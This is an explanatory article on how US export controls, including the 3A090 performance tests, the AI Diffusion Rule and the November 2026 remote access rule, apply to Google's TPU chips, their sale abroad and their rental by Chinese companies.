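# US export controls on AI chips and Google's TPUs

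## Are TPUs covered by US chip controls when they are made in Taiwan?

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are Google's chips for training and running AI models. Google has used them in its data centres since 2015 and rented them to cloud customers since 2018. TPUs specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers very fast, and Google wires thousands of them together into a single machine. Google designs them in the United States, most generations with the US chip company Broadcom. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them.

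The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether such chips may go abroad. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sorts goods into numbered categories and restricts them by destination, recipient and use. Shipping hardware or sending software code out of the United States counts as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR also apply to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country.

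A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The applicant tells BIS what the goods are, who will receive them and for what purpose, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which ranges from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. Goods that are "subject to the EAR" are under BIS's jurisdiction, but many of them need no licence for most destinations.

BIS has jurisdiction over TPUs made in Taiwan. Every generation that Google has offered since TPU v4 appears to fall in category 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, and computers built around those chips fall in category 4A090. Exporters normally classify their own products, but Google does not seem to have published a classification for any data centre TPU. The classifications of particular generations below are therefore calculated from Google's published specifications.

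### From Google's design to a data centre abroad

For the TPU v4, announced in 2021, Google's engineers finished the design in the United States and sent the files to TSMC in Taiwan. Those files are technology subject to the EAR, so sending them was the first export, before any chip was made. Sending such files to Taiwan does not normally require a licence. BIS also has a standing exception for making controlled chips abroad, called License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing.

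TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers, using machines and software largely from American companies. A packaging plant joins the finished chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an assembler mounts it on a board and puts the board in a server. If the chip goes to the United States first, it is subject to the EAR because everything on US soil is, wherever it was made, and sending it out again is an export.

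A server that goes straight from Asia to a Google data centre in, say, Finland is a harder case, because a Taiwanese company made the chip and it has never been in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The version for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* sets out two conditions that a foreign-made item has to meet, a product scope and a destination scope.

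For the TPU, the product scope comes down to two facts:

1. The chip has to belong to a listed category, of which 3A090 is the important one here.
2. It has to be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of US technology.

The second fact is hardly in doubt for a chip made at one of TSMC's advanced plants, so whether the chip falls within the product scope depends almost entirely on the first fact, its performance.

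The range of destinations covered has changed far more. The October 2022 rules applied only to exports to China and other highly controlled countries, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the rule to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6, the US lists of close partners. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns. The 2023 rule also introduced a licence requirement for exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, which BIS reaffirmed in May 2026, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports.

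In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips, also extended the foreign direct product rule to destinations worldwide. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the plan, and for a year and a half companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule resolved this by rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule but keeping the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope and the manufacturing exception, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

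US law therefore applies to the server on its way to Finland, even though Finland is not on any list of restricted countries. Google needs no licence just to send the server there, but BIS can attach conditions to how the chips are used later or who may receive them next, without first having to establish jurisdiction over a Taiwanese-made chip in Finland. That jurisdiction would have been much harder to argue under the 2023 version of the rule.

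### The performance tests

All of this depends on whether the chip is in 3A090, and BIS has defined that category in two ways.

The October 2022 test had two parts, and a chip had to meet both. First, its processing power, measured as peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. Second, it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to ordinary memory.

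Multiplying by bit length puts chips with different number formats on one scale. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the two products often come out equal. In the 2023 rewrite the measure acquired a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a fuller definition:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

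A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Data sheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2, so the advertised figure can be multiplied by the bit length without doubling it again. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, and the rate is the one for ordinary dense matrices. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

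TPU v4 has a peak of 275 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 275 × 16 = 4,400, about 8% under the processing limit. It runs 8-bit numbers no faster, so the 8-bit figure is only 2,200 and does not affect the result. Nvidia's A100, the chip that the thresholds fit most closely, comes to 4,992. Google's 2023 paper on TPU v4 lists six communication links at 50 gigabytes per second each. If that figure is for one direction, as seems likely, the total in both directions is 600, exactly at the limit for links, and TPU v4 fell outside the 2022 version of 3A090 only because of its processing power.

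A TPU v4 shipped directly from Taiwan in early 2023 was apparently also outside the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, because the rule's product scope relied on the same category. There is no sign that Google used this gap to send TPUs to China.

The second test took effect on 17 November 2023. A chip is now in 3A090.a, the upper band, if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
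- a TPP of at least 1,600 together with a performance density of at least 5.92

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's relevant die area in square millimetres. Only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards that area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large die made with older technology. A second, lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

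BIS dropped the communication criterion because it had proved easy to engineer around. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but could be sold legally in China because the links between chips were slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links make it harder to train a large model across many chips, but evidently not hard enough to satisfy BIS. If processing power were the only trigger, though, the next move would have been to sell many small chips, each just below 4,800 TPP. The density criterion is meant to prevent this, since a quarter of a powerful chip has a quarter of the TPP but the same density.

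One company or group complained in the public comments that only a few experts could understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but said it was changing the text of 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations.

The rewrite reverses the result for TPU v4. Google's paper gives a die area of under 600 square millimetres, on a 7-nanometre process that uses the modern kind of transistor. The density is above 7.3 (4,400 ÷ 600), so the chip falls under 3A090.a. The density would drop below 5.92 only if the die were larger than 743 square millimetres.

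The table applies both tests to the generations since v4. Rates are Google's published peaks in trillions of operations per second.

| Generation | Peak rate and bit length | TPP | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | Not met (TPP too low) | 3A090.a, through density above 7.3 |
| TPU v5e | 394 at 8 bits | 3,152 | Not met (TPP and links too low) | 3A090.a if the die is under about 532 mm², otherwise 3A090.b |
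| TPU v5p | 459 at 16 bits | 7,344 | Met | 3A090.a |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | 918 at 16 bits | 14,688 | Met | 3A090.a |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | Met | 3A090.a |
| TPU 8t (eighth generation, training) | about 12,600 at 4 bits | about 50,400 | Met | 3A090.a |
| TPU 8i (eighth generation, inference) | about 10,100 at 4 bits | about 40,400 | Met | 3A090.a |

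The 2022 column is partly hypothetical because Google released v5p and all later TPUs after the second test had replaced the first. For the two eighth-generation chips, the table treats the advertised peak as a 4-bit rate, the reading that gives the lowest TPP. If either chip can sustain more than half that rate on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is higher, but its classification doesn't change because both chips are already far above 4,800.

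Only v5e's band is in real doubt, because Google has not published the chip's die area. It has one processing core where v4 has two, and it is newer, so its die is probably smaller than 532 square millimetres, which would put it in 3A090.a. Even if the die were about 858 square millimetres, the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece, the density would be about 3.7, well inside the lower band, 3A090.b. So v5e is a controlled chip on any plausible assumption. It is less certain whether TPU v3, which is two generations older, is controlled. Its TPP of about 1,970 puts it near the bottom edge of 3A090.b, and the answer depends on the exact size of its die, for which Google has given only upper limits.

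The band matters because the 2023 rule created a licence exception that lets exporters of certain less powerful chips notify BIS before shipping instead of applying for a licence. Under a January 2026 policy, BIS can license some 3A090.a chips for China on certain conditions. One condition, set out in the Federal Register (2026), caps the volume at half of what the maker ships to US customers.

### What TSMC has to assume

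Google can calculate these figures for its own chips. This is harder for TSMC, which makes chips to customers' designs and mostly has to rely on what they say the finished product will do. In 2024 it emerged that dies TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched dies found in an AI processor from Huawei, which the US had cut off from TSMC years earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded that January with a due diligence rule for foundries, the companies that manufacture other firms' designs, and for the contractors that package and test the chips. If a logic chip is made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, the foundry must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The foundry must then treat it as a controlled AI chip unless someone overcomes that presumption.

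There were three ways to do that. The first depends on who designed the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of approved designers, and a foundry may rely on what they report about their own products. Designers that have applied to join the list can count as "authorized" for 180 days, and in April BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026. In the other two, either the foundry or a packaging company approved by BIS could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, a rough sign that it is too small to be a leading AI chip. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of these two routes, and counts 24 approved packaging companies, six of them Korean.

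The November 2026 rule closes both transistor-count routes to any designer that is located in, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer now has to get approved status, or the foundry has to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states the aim as "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip plants elsewhere. It describes a scheme in which a shell company set up in South-east Asia with Chinese money splits an AI chip into pieces that each stay under the transistor limit, and a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea makes them in good faith.

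Within a day, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Those customers can generally still order chips on the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also includes closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in the US or Europe. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules and does not comment on market rumours. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, though Reuters could not verify under what arrangements.

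None of this reporting mentions TPUs, and there is little reason it should, because Google is based in California and the November rule does not take any route away from it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, seems to have been on the approved list since it began in January 2025, but The Straits Times names only Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Realtek as examples and adds that the list contains no mainland Chinese firm.

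Whether Google is on the list makes almost no difference for TPUs. Being listed lets TSMC rely on Google's own description of a chip, but an honest description of Ironwood puts it in 3A090.a, the same classification TSMC would otherwise have to presume. Approved status matters more for the other chips TSMC makes for Google on advanced processes, such as the processors in Pixel phones. Those chips are far below the AI thresholds, but without a way to overcome the presumption, TSMC would have to handle them as if they were TPUs.

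## Where outside China may Google install or sell TPUs?

Google can put TPUs in its own data centres in most countries without a licence. In Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, companies from outside the United States have needed a licence for such chips since 19 November 2026, but Google doesn't need one as long as the exporter reports the shipments to BIS. Google seems to need a licence in Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. If Google sells TPUs, whether it needs a licence depends mostly on where the chips are going and where the buyer has its headquarters.

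These rules are looser than the ones that the Biden administration issued a week before it left office.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send any chip in 3A090.a, the upper band to which nearly all recent TPUs belong, to any country in the world. How much the requirement mattered in practice depended on the country:

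- Eighteen allies, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from the US or one of these allies could receive chips there without a licence if they first certified that they would meet certain conditions. One was that they would not rent companies from other countries enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. BIS left its existing restrictions in place.
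- Everywhere else, from Singapore and India to Poland and Switzerland. Larger orders generally needed a licence, and for local buyers BIS would presume approval only until the country reached a fixed limit.

The limit was 790,000,000 TPP per country in total from 2025 to 2027. That is about 21,400 Ironwood chips, at 36,912 TPP each, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google builds Ironwood into "pods" of up to 9,216 chips that work as one machine, so the limit was a little over two full pods.

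BIS could double this limit for a country whose government gave security assurances. Beyond that limit, a single buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 730 Ironwood chips, and the exporter only had to notify BIS. A local data centre company that passed a security review could also get its own allocation, which rose to 5,064,000,000 TPP per country in 2027, or about 137,000 Ironwood chips.

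The country limit would have constrained Google as a seller more than as an owner of data centres. BIS would presume approval for companies with headquarters in the US, even in a country such as Singapore. But Google would still have had to apply for licences, and to avoid doing so repeatedly it could have applied to become a "Universal Validated End User". This status let a company from the US or a listed ally build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. A US company that accepted it had to keep to three caps on where it placed its AI computing power:

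- at most 50% outside the United States
- at most 25% outside the United States and the eighteen allies
- at most 7% in any one country outside that group

BIS measured these shares in TPP across the whole corporate group, so Google's shares would have been percentages of Alphabet's total. If Alphabet had owned the equivalent of, say, one million Ironwood chips, it could have placed 70,000 of them in Singapore, more than three times the ordinary limit for the entire country. It would also have had to tell BIS about each new data centre 180 days before sending chips there.

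The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first justified the rule as a response to smuggling. Chinese companies had bought advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover, and a worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where chips went and attach conditions. BIS also wanted the clusters that train the most advanced models to stay in the US and allied countries, so it set the allocations for validated local companies to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the frontier. But it accepted that US developers might need large clusters abroad, and that other countries could not get the full benefit of AI without chips. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, called the aim "responsible diffusion".

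Google objected to the rule in its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. It supported the security goals but feared the rule would be counterproductive because it imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Microsoft, which faced the same caps, had said in January that it was confident it could comply, but it later asked the new administration to change the rule too.

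It's hard to judge how much the caps would have hurt Google, because it does not publish the share of its computing power in each country. Most of its large data centre sites are in the United States, so the 50% cap was probably not an immediate problem. The 7% cap could have mattered more if Google had wanted to serve much of South-east Asia from one country. The six months' notice would have been a nuisance in any case, as cloud companies were racing to add capacity.

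### Would the rule have covered Gemini?

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and someone needs to run a copy of it. BIS created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (models whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that a stolen copy is permanent and easy to duplicate, so even one theft could be very damaging.

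Google does not disclose how much computation it uses to train Gemini, its main family of AI models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold of 10^26, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of the first generation, released in late 2023 and early 2024. Later flagship models very probably exceeded the threshold. A single Ironwood pod running at 40% of its peak 8-bit rate would reach it in about 68 days, and Google has many pods.

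The threshold could also rise, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. Older versions of Gemini would therefore have become exempt as open models improved.

The control would not have affected most of Google's business with the newest versions. A licence exception let US companies store weights in their own data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, if they took specified security measures. BIS placed no new restrictions on people who use a model through an app or a programming interface, because they never receive the weights.

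Google would have had trouble placing copies on customers' premises. Since 2025 it has offered a version of Gemini that runs on servers at the customer's site, for governments and companies that won't send their data to a public cloud. Google would have needed a licence to deliver a Gemini model above the threshold to a customer from, say, Singapore or India, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

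### The repeal and the headquarters rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and issued three guidance documents, including advice on preventing the diversion of AI chips, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS argued that the rule burdened industry, "stifled American innovation" and strained relations with countries relegated to a second tier, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Google had made a similar complaint about burdens.

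But an agency can't repeal a regulation by press release, so the text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the EAR until November 2026. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything, but they thought the finding added to the confusion.

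The headquarters rule caused the most confusion. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send controlled AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are delivered. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part of this requirement that covers the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether they could now ship these chips without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia.

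On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS answered that they could not. The headquarters rule had applied continuously since November 2023, and the promise not to enforce covered only shipments to other companies. BIS did allow "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice, but Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that it did not define the term. BIS also directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* says this may be a sign that BIS expected exporters to review their past sales.

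Under the headquarters rule, Google can't sell Ironwood servers to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company such as ByteDance without a licence. The rule does not restrict Google's own data centres, because Alphabet is based in California. The year of doubt probably mattered much less to Google than to companies that dealt in Nvidia chips, since Google had barely begun to sell TPUs.

The formal repeal came with the remote access rule of November 2026. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and deleted category 4E091, so model weights, including Gemini's, no longer have a special export category. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as Morrison Foerster explains.

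### The licence for five countries

In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement for sending controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. BIS says the five have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

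Google operates or has announced data centres in all five countries. It has cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve customers in one area) in Singapore, Indonesia (Jakarta) and Brazil (São Paulo). In 2024 it announced investments of $2 billion in Malaysia and $1 billion in Thailand, both including data centres.

The requirement does not apply to chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as BIS receives reports on the shipments. Accounts differ on who must file them. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt US companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file. When Google ships servers to itself, it files the reports under either account.

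The table compares the AI Diffusion Rule with the rules in force in December 2026. It applies the general rules to TPUs and does not record any decisions by BIS. It assumes that the data centre does not supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Doing so can trigger a separate licence requirement anywhere in the world.

| Who receives the TPUs, and where | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | December 2026 |
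|---|---|---|
| Google in Finland | No licence, after certification | No licence |
| Google in Singapore | Licence or validated status | No licence, with reporting |
| Google in Saudi Arabia | Licence or validated status | Licence |
| Oracle in Malaysia | Licence or validated status | No licence, with reporting |
| A Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Licence or validated status; notice only for up to about 730 Ironwood chips a year | Licence |
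| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence |

### Google's own data centre in Singapore

Suppose Google orders Ironwood servers for its Singapore data centre and an assembler ships them straight from Taiwan. The servers are under US jurisdiction, and Singapore is one of the five countries. The recipient is a Google subsidiary whose ultimate parent is Alphabet, so the exemption applies and Google needs no licence. If the assembler counts as the exporter, the assembler, rather than Google, may have to report.

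The exemption depends on who receives the chips. If Google later sold the used servers to a Singaporean company, the sale would be a transfer within the country and would need a licence.

The exemption for US companies appears to cover only the five newly added countries, so Google would need a licence to add TPUs to its cloud region in Dammam, Saudi Arabia. It needs no licence to add them in Singapore, even though BIS has just singled out Singapore for its risk of diversion.

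### Selling TPUs to Oracle or to a Malaysian operator

Until recently, Google rented out time on its data centre TPUs and kept the hardware, so the question of selling them hardly came up. This began to change in 2025. That September, The Information reported that Fluidstack, a cloud company then based in London, had agreed to host TPUs in a New York data centre, with Google guaranteeing up to $3.2 billion if Fluidstack could not pay its lease. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had placed two orders worth $21 billion in total. The first, for $10 billion, was for complete racks of Ironwood chips. Meta was also reportedly discussing TPUs for its own data centres from 2027.

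In 2026 Alphabet told investors that it would start delivering TPUs to selected customers for their own data centres. By December 2026 Google had taken orders for TPU hardware, and the largest known order was worth billions of dollars. The best-known buyers and prospects were American, and Google does not seem to have published a breakdown of sales by country.

Suppose Google sells Ironwood servers to Oracle, a cloud company, for use abroad. Oracle could install them in Germany or Japan without a licence. In Malaysia, the exemption would cover Oracle because its headquarters are in the United States, but the exporter would have to report the shipment. In Saudi Arabia, the sale would need a licence.

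Google would also have to look into how Oracle planned to use the chips. If Google knew that the data centre would provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, it would need a licence for the sale in any of these countries. This problem is new for Google, because it knows who rents TPUs in its own cloud but after a sale depends on what the buyer discloses about customers.

A Malaysian operator would need a licence under the new requirement, even if it had no connection with China and wanted only a few servers. Until 18 November 2026, Google could in practice have made the same sale without a licence. The new rule temporarily allows some shipments that were already on their way, but not orders that Google had yet to ship. It is too early to tell how readily BIS will grant these licences.

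It is less clear whether the exemption covers a Malaysian operator that buys TPUs to lease all of them to a US company. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering US "ultimate consignees or end users", which suggests that a US tenant might be enough even if the owner is Malaysian. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in its summary only to chips "destined to" US companies. Many AI companies lease computing power from local operators, so Google would probably want written confirmation from BIS before relying on the broader reading.

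## Can Chinese companies use TPUs through the cloud?

Chinese companies can rent TPUs, and export rules do not appear to limit how many they can rent in Google's US data centres. In data centres outside the US, the limit has been about 325 Ironwood chips since 19 November 2026. Renting more requires a licence from BIS, unless the chips run a recommender system, which is software that picks products or videos for each user. These answers are inferences from general rules for advanced AI chips, and Google does not seem to have explained how it applies those rules to TPUs.

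### Why renting a chip was not an export

When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Tokyo, it sends code and data over the internet and gets results back, but the chip stays in Tokyo. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, a US company could let foreigners use a controlled program on its server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

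Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy. In a third country such as Malaysia or Japan, they could rent from a local operator that had imported the chips lawfully. They could also rent chips in the United States that had never been exported.

The headquarters rule did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting chips in third countries, because it covers chips "for" a Chinese company, and a Malaysian operator is not one. But if the operator buys the chips specifically to serve a Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that they are for the tenant. In the November 2026 rule, BIS makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable".

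BIS had also restricted some remote use before November 2026. In May 2025 it warned that exporters could need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under the January 2026 policy for licensing some chips to China itself, the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users and the applicant must list remote users in China, Belarus, Cuba and certain other countries, according to the Federal Register.

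Google has no cloud region in mainland China. It has one in Hong Kong, but US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Google could not install recent TPUs there without a licence.

### What Chinese companies have rented

In 2024, The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were renting Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies. The same year, Reuters found in Chinese tender documents that at least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted US chips or AI models through cloud services. Some of these purchases were small. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

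Later reports describe much larger rentals from other providers. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese company whose site there had about 15,000 of them. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the Indonesian cluster has about 83 million TPP and the whole Osaka site about 540 million, compared with the new rule's threshold of 12 million.

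A report in July 2026 said that Google was supplying AI services to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If that means access to Gemini, these companies were buying a model's output rather than renting chips. A company that rents chips decides what they run and can use them to train its own model from scratch. A Gemini customer only sends questions and gets answers, though it can use those answers to train a model of its own, a practice called distillation.

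Chinese researchers have also used TPUs. Around 2020, Yiming Cui and colleagues at a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech technology company iFLYTEK trained Chinese language models on small clusters of TPU v3, a chip that may not fall under 3A090. They acknowledged support from Google's programme of free TPU time for researchers, now called the TPU Research Cloud. The best-known reports of large Chinese rentals all concern Nvidia chips, and it is unclear whether any Chinese company rents TPUs on a similar scale.

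### How the remote access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

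BIS attached the licence requirement to the hardware and did not redefine renting as exporting. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers chips in 3A090, or computers built around them, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the hardware to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial.

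Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns them. The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies when a Chinese company rents through a Singaporean reseller.

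Suppose Google sends Ironwood servers to its data centre in Finland to run Gemini, with no plan to rent them to anyone in China. Google needs no licence. If ByteDance asks to rent 500 of them a year later, the servers would stay in Finland but their use would change. The EAR can treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, and Google would need a licence before providing the service. The same would apply to a company that bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export.

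Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS would punish them by cutting off new chips, which may be easier to defend legally than treating the existing service as a violation. Such a penalty would affect Google quickly because it continually installs new TPUs.

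The exemption for commercial recommender systems could matter a good deal for TPUs. BIS says that these systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, do not pose the same threat to national security. Recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables of users and products, and TPUs have special circuits for this, called SparseCores. A Chinese online retailer could apparently rent thousands of TPUs abroad for recommendations without a licence. But Google would have to make sure the customer wasn't also training a language model on them, which may be hard to tell from outside because some newer recommenders are built much like language models.

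### How many TPUs reach the threshold

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The table assumes that aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP, as it was under the AI Diffusion Rule. It uses the TPP figures calculated earlier from Google's specifications.

| Generation | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Chips in a full pod |
|---|---|---|---|
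| TPU v4 | 4,400 | 2,728 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5e | 3,152 | 3,808 | 256 |
| TPU v5p | 7,344 | 1,634 | 8,960 |
| Trillium | 14,688 | 817 | 256 |
| Ironwood | 36,912 | 326 | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | about 50,400 | about 240 | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | about 40,400 | about 300 | 1,152 |

A full Ironwood pod's TPP is about 28 times the threshold. Google also offers Ironwood in groups of 256 chips, which total about 9.4 million TPP. A Chinese company could therefore rent one group abroad but not two.

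This is far below what a leading developer uses today, but it's enough to train a serious model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 in a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, with a combined TPP of about 32 million. At the same efficiency, the run would have taken about five months with 12 million TPP.

It is unclear whether Google would have to add up the use of separate Chinese customers. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 200 Ironwood chips in Tokyo, each would use about 7.4 million TPP, and together they would use about 22 million. Google would need a licence only if BIS counts them together.

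Spreading the chips over several sites may not help either. The threshold applies to a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Google's cloud regions seem to fit much of this description because they share a private worldwide network, many of Google's services copy data between regions, and Google trained the first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

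On the other hand, a customer usually rents TPUs in one place, and chips on different continents aren't one machine just because Google owns the cables between them. Google could treat distant regions separately if BIS looks at how the rented chips work together, but nearly everything Google owns could be one linked data centre if BIS looks at the whole network.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests linking as a topic for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services.

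### Does the rule cover Gemini?

The licence requirement covers "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". A Chinese company that uses Gemini heavily arguably has indirect access to the TPUs that run it. BIS also says it wants to keep its adversaries from running advanced models as well as training them.

The more natural reading, at least for ordinary use, is that a Gemini customer has access to a model and not to computing power. The same TPUs answer questions from many customers at once, so it would be hard to say how much TPP any one of them was using. A customer's share is easier to work out if it pays Google to reserve capacity. If Google set aside 400 Ironwood chips to answer one Chinese company's requests, the arrangement would look much more like a rental, and Google would be taking a risk by assuming that the rule did not apply.

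### TPUs in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

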